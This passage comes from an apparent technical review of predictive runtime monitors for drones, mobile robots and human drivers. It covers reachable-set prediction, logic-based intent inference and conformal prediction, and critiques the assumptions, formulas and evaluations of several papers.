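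The bound holds only under further assumptions, one of which is that the noise stays within its limits. If the noise at each step independently has a 99% chance of staying within its interval, it stays there for all 15 steps of a 6-second prediction with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. The calculation leaves out the other 14% of cases, so a reported bound of 0.05 would rise to 0.19 if they were included. Using a 99.93% interval at each step would bring the combined probability back to 0.99, but the sets would be larger.

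A more serious problem is that the two halves of the monitor make different assumptions about steering. The mixing step amounts to a 30% chance, at every step, that the turn rate jumps to a random point on the grid, so the chance of 15 steps without a jump is less than 0.5%. The forward model rules out all jumps larger than 0.045. Chou and colleagues intend the two rules to capture the same effect, but only the first allows a sudden hard turn. If the drone makes one after the prediction, it can leave every set that the monitor considered.

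The grid leaves another, smaller gap. Each set starts from one exact turn rate, but the true rate will usually lie between two grid points. An error of 0.01 radians per second moves a drone flying at 15 m/s about 2.7 metres sideways in 6 seconds. The allowance for changes in steering will often cover this error, but starting each set from a small range of turn rates would close the gap.

The stored sets also assume that position measurements are accurate to 0.1 metres, which is optimistic for GPS. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, allowed for 1.5 metres of error on their drones. The replay test could not reveal this problem because the researchers placed the obstacles relative to the recorded path. The monitor also checks for a collision only at the moment N steps ahead. Checking every step up to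 N would help, but a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 6 metres per step and could still cross a 5-metre obstacle between two checks.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, criticise the monitor on similar grounds. They accept that the reachable sets are certified, but point out that the estimation step has no guarantee. They instead train neural networks to predict from noisy measurements whether a system will become unsafe, then use conformal prediction to attach a guarantee. This technique measures the network's errors on separate examples with known outcomes, and uses them to decide which answers to include for a new case so that the true one is among them with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

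That guarantee covers estimation and prediction together, but it requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with the examples, and successive measurements from a single flight are not. In tests on six simulated systems, coverage on such sequences was still between about 93% and 96%. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't bound the risk in a particular situation, whereas a valid reachable set would.

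### Later ways to predict on board

If the vehicle model is simple enough, a monitor can calculate reachable sets as it runs instead of looking them up in a stored table. Phillips and colleagues calculate them for the next 4 seconds in about 5 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. Their program first finds a coarse box around the possible positions, then repeats the calculation with smaller and smaller time steps until its time runs out. A box is therefore always available, and any spare time makes it tighter.

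In outdoor flights with eight drones, the system detected all 140 deliberate collision courses, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. Each drone broadcasts its own box to the others by radio. These messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, far longer than the calculation, and about 40% never arrived. The approach also requires the drones to cooperate, whereas the 2020 monitor needs only measurements of the other vehicle's motion.

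More detailed models still take longer. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) calculates how far a nearby vehicle could move in one direction, such as towards the robot, when the model is uncertain. This takes 0.154 seconds for a prediction 1.65 seconds ahead, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full reachable set. But the faster method can underestimate the distance, by up to 4.8% in the reported directions, so it lacks the guarantee that an over-approximation provides.

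*Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* stays closer to the 2020 design. Its monitor uses measurements to estimate the probabilities of several motion models, then predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the drone with a chosen probability. That probability covers uncertainty in both the predicted motion and the choice of model, so the monitor has no separate step that cuts off the noise.

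A monitor can also work without a vehicle model. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) fits a polynomial in time to the last few observed states and extends it into the future. On a simulated racing car, this method caught at least 99% of violations up to one second ahead, and each update took about 2 milliseconds or less. When predicting one second ahead, it also raised false alarms in 10% to 26% of the time steps with no upcoming violation, depending on the type of controller. It predicts a single path rather than a set, and its error bound requires smooth motion with known limits on the derivatives. Its predictions fail during a sudden swerve for much the same reason as the 2020 monitor's.

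A better estimate of the starting state could help too. The 2020 monitor draws a fixed box around the latest measurement, but a monitor can narrow down the true state by combining many measurements. If it represents the possible states as a zonotope, each new measurement adds generators, so it must regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler, slightly larger one. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that chooses the simplification method each time instead of always using the same one. For a simulated robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region, this cut the false-alarm rate from 29.7% to about 1.8%, with no missed violations. The fastest versions handled ten measurements per second on a Raspberry Pi 5. The monitor judges only where the arm is now, but its zonotope could replace the fixed box as the starting point for a prediction.

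## Monitors that infer what a robot is trying to do

Suppose a delivery robot is driving north along a corridor and will turn right at the next junction to reach a loading bay. Its speed and steering don't indicate the turn until it begins. A monitor that extrapolates motion, like the 2020 collision monitor, will either predict that the robot goes straight or include so many possible turns that its reachable sets fill the junction. Someone who knew about the loading bay could easily predict the right turn.

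*Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) presents a monitor that uses a robot's recent positions to estimate its intent, meaning the task it is carrying out, and then predicts how the robot would go about that task. This works only if robots take efficient routes. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan consider that reasonable in many settings, because operators want to complete as many missions as possible with limited resources.

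### Intents as formulas

The monitor needs a complete, up-to-date map, divided into cells. Some cells belong to labelled regions, and each move between neighbouring cells has a weight, such as its length.

Intents are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always", so ◇π₃ ∧ □¬π₅ means "reach region 3 at some point and never enter region 5". Every intent in the 2021 monitor has this form, listing regions to reach, in any order, and regions to avoid. In the tests, each region was on one list or the other, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible intents for a map with five regions. None of these exactly describes a robot whose task allows it to either enter or avoid a region.

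Temporal logic can express much more than this, but the monitor observes only a finite stretch of movement. Entering a forbidden region refutes the intent, and a robot that reaches its last target has done everything the intent requires up to that point. No finite observation could confirm or refute an intent like "keep returning to region 3 forever", because the robot might take arbitrarily long to make its first visit.

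### From routes to probabilities

For each intent, the monitor builds an automaton, a state machine that records which targets the robot has reached and whether it has entered a forbidden region. The monitor then combines the automaton with the map to form a graph in which each node is a cell paired with a stage of the task. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the lowest cost of completing the task from each cell.

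The paper defines this cost as always starting from the automaton's first state, so earlier visits don't count. If a robot has visited A and is heading to B, the intent "reach A and B" would require it to return to A. The monitor therefore has to shift probability towards "reach B and avoid A", although the robot's task has not changed.

The costs become probabilities through a rule called Boltzmann noisy rationality. For a robot in cell x with intent φ, the probability of moving to a neighbouring cell c is proportional to

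exp(−β · (cost of moving from x to c + lowest cost of completing φ from c))

The constant β sets how rational the robot is. At β = 0 the robot picks moves at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the optimal route.

For example, suppose a robot is heading for either A or B, and can step towards one or the other. The better step for its goal has a total cost of 5 and the worse step a total cost of 7. With β = 1, the robot takes the better step with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.881. The monitor then sees the robot step towards A:

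| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total cost of a step towards A | 5 | 7 |
| Probability of that step, given the goal | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Probability after Bayes' rule | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Probability after mixing | 0.767 | 0.233 |

The last row applies the same mixing step as the 2020 monitor, again with ε = 0.3, in case the robot changes its goal. The probability of A depends strongly on β. Bayes' rule would give 0.731 with β = 0.5 and 0.982 with β = 2.

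To forecast positions, the monitor simulates 300 possible paths. At each simulated step it draws an intent according to the current probabilities, then draws a move using the Boltzmann rule. It also repeats the mixing at every step, so the forecast soon loses most of what the monitor has inferred about the robot's intent. In the example, the probability of drawing A falls from 0.767 to 0.545 after five steps and 0.508 after ten. Because the monitor draws a new intent at each step, a simulated robot can head for A on one step and B on the next. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge this and expect better accuracy from a version in which intents persist.

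Even so, the monitor can predict a turn before it begins. After seven steps of the paper's example run, the monitor could not determine which of three regions was the robot's goal, but it gave a high probability to a right turn while the robot was still moving straight up the map.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on two kinds of paths. They generated the first kind with a probabilistic roadmap planner, which joins randomly chosen positions into a network of routes and usually finds a path close to the best one. The maps for these paths had 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 cells and three or five regions. The researchers randomly made some regions obstacles and the rest targets, so the true intent was always on the monitor's list of possible intents.

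The other paths came from THÖR, a public dataset of people walking around a room of 8.4 by 18.8 metres. The room had five goal locations and an obstacle in the middle. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan divided it into 50 × 50 cells and picked 277 path segments at random.

Forecasts ten steps ahead were correct nearly 70% of the time. Accuracy fell with longer horizons and with more regions. It was about as high for real people as for the planner's paths, which Yoon and Sankaranarayanan take as partial support for their assumption that people move efficiently.

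However, a forecast counted as correct if it gave the true cell a probability of at least 0.01, meaning that only three of the 300 simulations had to land there. Up to 100 cells can meet that threshold at once, so a "correct" forecast may not narrow down the robot's future position much. Borderline results also depend on chance, since a cell whose exact probability under the model is 0.01 is reached by fewer than three simulations about 42% of the time. On the other hand, a forecast that missed by even one cell counted as wrong.

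On a laptop, evaluating 32 intents took 0.16 on the smallest map, 0.56 on the 50 × 50 map and 2.13 on the largest (the table gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds). The simulations took another 0.55 for a ten-step forecast. If each step is a move to a neighbouring cell, ten steps in the THÖR room cover roughly 2 to 4 metres. A person walking at 1 m/s would cover that distance in 2 to 4 seconds, and the monitor's calculations would take about 1.1 of those seconds. Storing the shortest-path costs for a fixed map could reduce the calculation time.

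The monitor gives no bound on missed violations. A robot that takes an inefficient route, or has a task that is not on the list, can end up in a cell that none of the simulations reached. The tests also scored only positions, so they did not measure how often the monitor misses violations or raises false alarms.

In the talk slides, Sankaranarayanan says that using intents greatly improves on extrapolation and gives better accuracy over longer horizons. The 2021 paper does not compare the two approaches on the same data, so it doesn't test this claim directly. The slides list two drawbacks of the 2021 monitor, its simplified robot dynamics and its restrictive language for intents. The simulated robot moves between cells with no momentum or turning circle, so it can reverse direction in a single step. The formulas don't describe what the robot will do after it reaches its targets.

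### Missions that never end

*Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) tracks an immediate goal separately from the mission that determines the goals after it. For example, a cook who keeps walking between a workstation and an oven might have the oven as an immediate goal and the repeated trips as a mission. Tracking the two separately lets the monitor consider repeating missions, which the 2021 version excluded.

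It represents each mission as a Büchi automaton, a finite state machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences. The automaton accepts a sequence if it can process the sequence in a way that visits designated "accepting" states infinitely often. Here each sequence lists the regions the robot visits, omitting the unlabelled cells in between. In the paper's example, the robot stays in region p₁ for some finite time, then cycles between p₁ and p₂ forever. The automaton reaches its accepting state each time the robot returns to p₁.

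To apply the Boltzmann rule, the monitor needs the cost of an infinite mission, but adding up infinitely many trips usually gives infinity. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan offer three alternatives. A discounted cost multiplies the cost of the j-th move by λʲ, where λ is between 0 and 1. The "cost-to-epoch" counts only the moves up to the first accepting state. A blended cost counts those moves in full and discounts the later ones. If each trip between p₁ and p₂ costs 10, waiting costs nothing and λ = 0.5, the example mission costs:

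| Method | Leave at once | Wait ten steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | 10 | 0.01 |
| Cost-to-epoch | 20 | 20 |
| Blended | 22.5 | 20.002 |

With discounting, the robot can bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero by putting off the first trip. The monitor uses this limit, so it assigns the mission a cost of zero, although a robot that waited forever would never carry it out. The cost-to-epoch neither rewards nor discourages waiting, so in the paper's example the Boltzmann rule gives waiting and leaving a probability of 0.5 each, however rational the robot is.

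The monitor keeps a "belief state", which assigns a probability to every state of every automaton. Whenever the robot reaches a labelled region, the monitor moves each state's probability along the transitions that match that region, or drops the probability if no transition matches. One hypothesis is a catch-all automaton that accepts every sequence, so it holds all the probability if the robot does something that no listed mission allows.

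The printed update formula wrongly divides by the total probability of the transitions that match the observed region, which cancels out how strongly a hypothesis predicted the visit. Suppose that a patrol mission makes the next region certain, the catch-all gives it a probability of 1/6, and both hypotheses start at 0.5. Bayes' rule would raise the patrol mission to 0.857 after the visit, but the printed formula would leave both at 0.5, and no mission could ever become more probable than the catch-all. Correct missions ranked highest in the tests, which suggests that the software doesn't follow the formula as printed.

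Yoon and Sankaranarayanan prove that a mission keeps a positive probability exactly when some continuation of the observed visits would satisfy it. The monitor therefore never rules out a mission that is still possible, but the proof does not show how accurate its forecasts are. The monitor also cannot restore a mission it has ruled out, so if a worker strays once into a forbidden region, the monitor can never label that worker correctly again. The paper suggests fixing this by mixing in a small chance of a change of intent at each step.

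To predict a series of goals, the monitor first estimates the next region from the robot's movement, much as the 2021 version does. It then updates the belief state as if the robot had arrived there and uses the automata to simulate the later goals. The mission therefore does not affect the prediction of the immediate goal.

The tests again used THÖR, now with six regions and more than 600 paths. Visitors walked between four regions in any order, a laboratory worker patrolled three in a fixed order, and a utility worker patrolled two. In every test, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan gave the monitor the catch-all along with either one wrong mission, the three correct missions, or the correct missions plus three or ten random ones.

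When the only candidate mission was wrong, the monitor gave the catch-all a high probability. In the other tests, the correct mission was the most probable for each role, although accuracy fell as the researchers added random missions. The monitor predicted the next three goals well for workers but less well for visitors. The paper shows these accuracies only in charts. The average computing time was under one second.

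Yoon and Sankaranarayanan attribute the weaker results for visitors to their inefficient routes. Visitors are also inherently harder to predict. The utility worker alternates between two regions, and the laboratory worker visits regions in a fixed order. A visitor has three regions to choose from after each stop, even if the monitor has identified the role correctly.

### Predicting a human driver

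The Boltzmann rule can also describe how a person steers a car. *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields* (Jensen, Luster and colleagues, including Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) assigns a risk score to each possible state of the car. The score rises as the car approaches an obstacle, leaves the centre of its lane or departs from its target speed. The model favours controls that avoid hard steering and braking and lead to a low-risk state a short "preview time" later. The team fitted it to 19 simulator drives by six students, who had to steer around four obstacles with their non-dominant hand. Of the four preview times tried, the longest, 1.2 seconds, fitted best in 94.7% of cases, so an even longer one might fit better. Predicted positions 20 seconds ahead were at most 1.5 metres from the driver's actual path, with a median of 0.76 metres, but this measure ignores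 whether the car was ahead of or behind its predicted position. The model predicted speed changes poorly, with a mean error of 2.5 m/s at 20 seconds. If these errors built up in one direction, they could put the car about 25 metres from its predicted place along the road. The evaluation also left out the two drives in which the driver hit an obstacle, the kind of event a safety monitor most needs to predict.

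### Conformal prediction

The intent monitors and the driver model come with no guarantee about how often their forecasts are right. Conformal prediction, which Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti used in their 2021 neural monitor, can add such a guarantee to any forecaster, even one whose model is wrong.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, describe the basic calculation for bounding a forecaster's error. The method runs the forecaster on K examples it did not train on and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The error on a new example will be no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

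Suppose that there are 99 held-out errors and δ = 0.1. The required rank is then 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, a circle of radius 1.2 metres around the next forecast will contain the true position with probability at least 90%. This is because, ignoring ties, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the circle contains the true position if the error is in the first 90. With fewer than nine held-out errors, the required rank would exceed the number of errors, and no finite circle would have a 90% guarantee.

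The same idea could improve the 2021 intent monitor. Its designers could use held-out paths to replace the fixed threshold of 0.01 with one that the true cell meets 90% of the time. At ten steps, the true cell met the 0.01 threshold only about 70% of the time, so the new threshold would be lower and the forecasts would cover more cells. If the simulations missed the true cell too often, the threshold would fall to zero and the forecast would cover the whole map.

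Conformal prediction also helps where good models are hard to build. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), for example, combines it with a prediction model and nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new case according to the most similar recorded ones.

The guarantee holds only on average, so forecasts for rare cases can still be poor. Suppose 90% of cars at a junction go straight. If the forecasts cover 98% of those cars but only 30% of the cars that turn, overall coverage is still above 90%. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calibrating the forecasts for each course of action separately. The monitor generates possible paths with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. It sorts the paths into groups such as "left", "right" and "straight",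 then calculates a range for how safely each group would satisfy the rule. In four case studies, these ranges were much narrower than a single range for all groups. This method comes close to intent inference, but it requires enough held-out examples of every course of action, including the rare ones.

A more serious weakness is that when conditions change, the held-out errors no longer represent the new errors. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simulated F-16 flight, calibrating a forecaster on altitudes with random noise of 3 feet (one standard deviation) and then testing it with noise of 4 feet. Over 50 repetitions with 2,000 held-out flights each, the ordinary method fell short of its 80% target.

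A robust version reached the target by using a wider range. If the change in conditions can alter the probability of any event by at most 0.15, a range that covers 95% of errors under the old conditions still covers at least 80% under the new ones. But the designer has to know a limit on the change in advance, and if probabilities could shift by 0.2, no finite range would guarantee 80%. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses ranges widened in this way to trigger a safety override whenever the worst path within the range would break the rule.

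In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the range small by matching the calibration data to current conditions. Their system measures an observable condition, such as traffic density, and uses a diffusion model to generate artificial forecast errors for it. The system adds a margin for the difference between the artificial errors and real ones. It needs some real data from current or similar conditions to estimate that margin.

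They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two moving obstacles in ten changed environments, with a coverage target of 90%. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions. Artificial data without the extra margin also led to some collisions. With the margin, the system met the coverage target in all ten environments and avoided almost all collisions. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate does not show that the forecasts were reliable.

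Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors and planning the next move took up to half a second, four times the simulation's time step of 0.125 seconds. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work cases where other agents react to the vehicle, such as a pedestrian stepping back from an approaching car.
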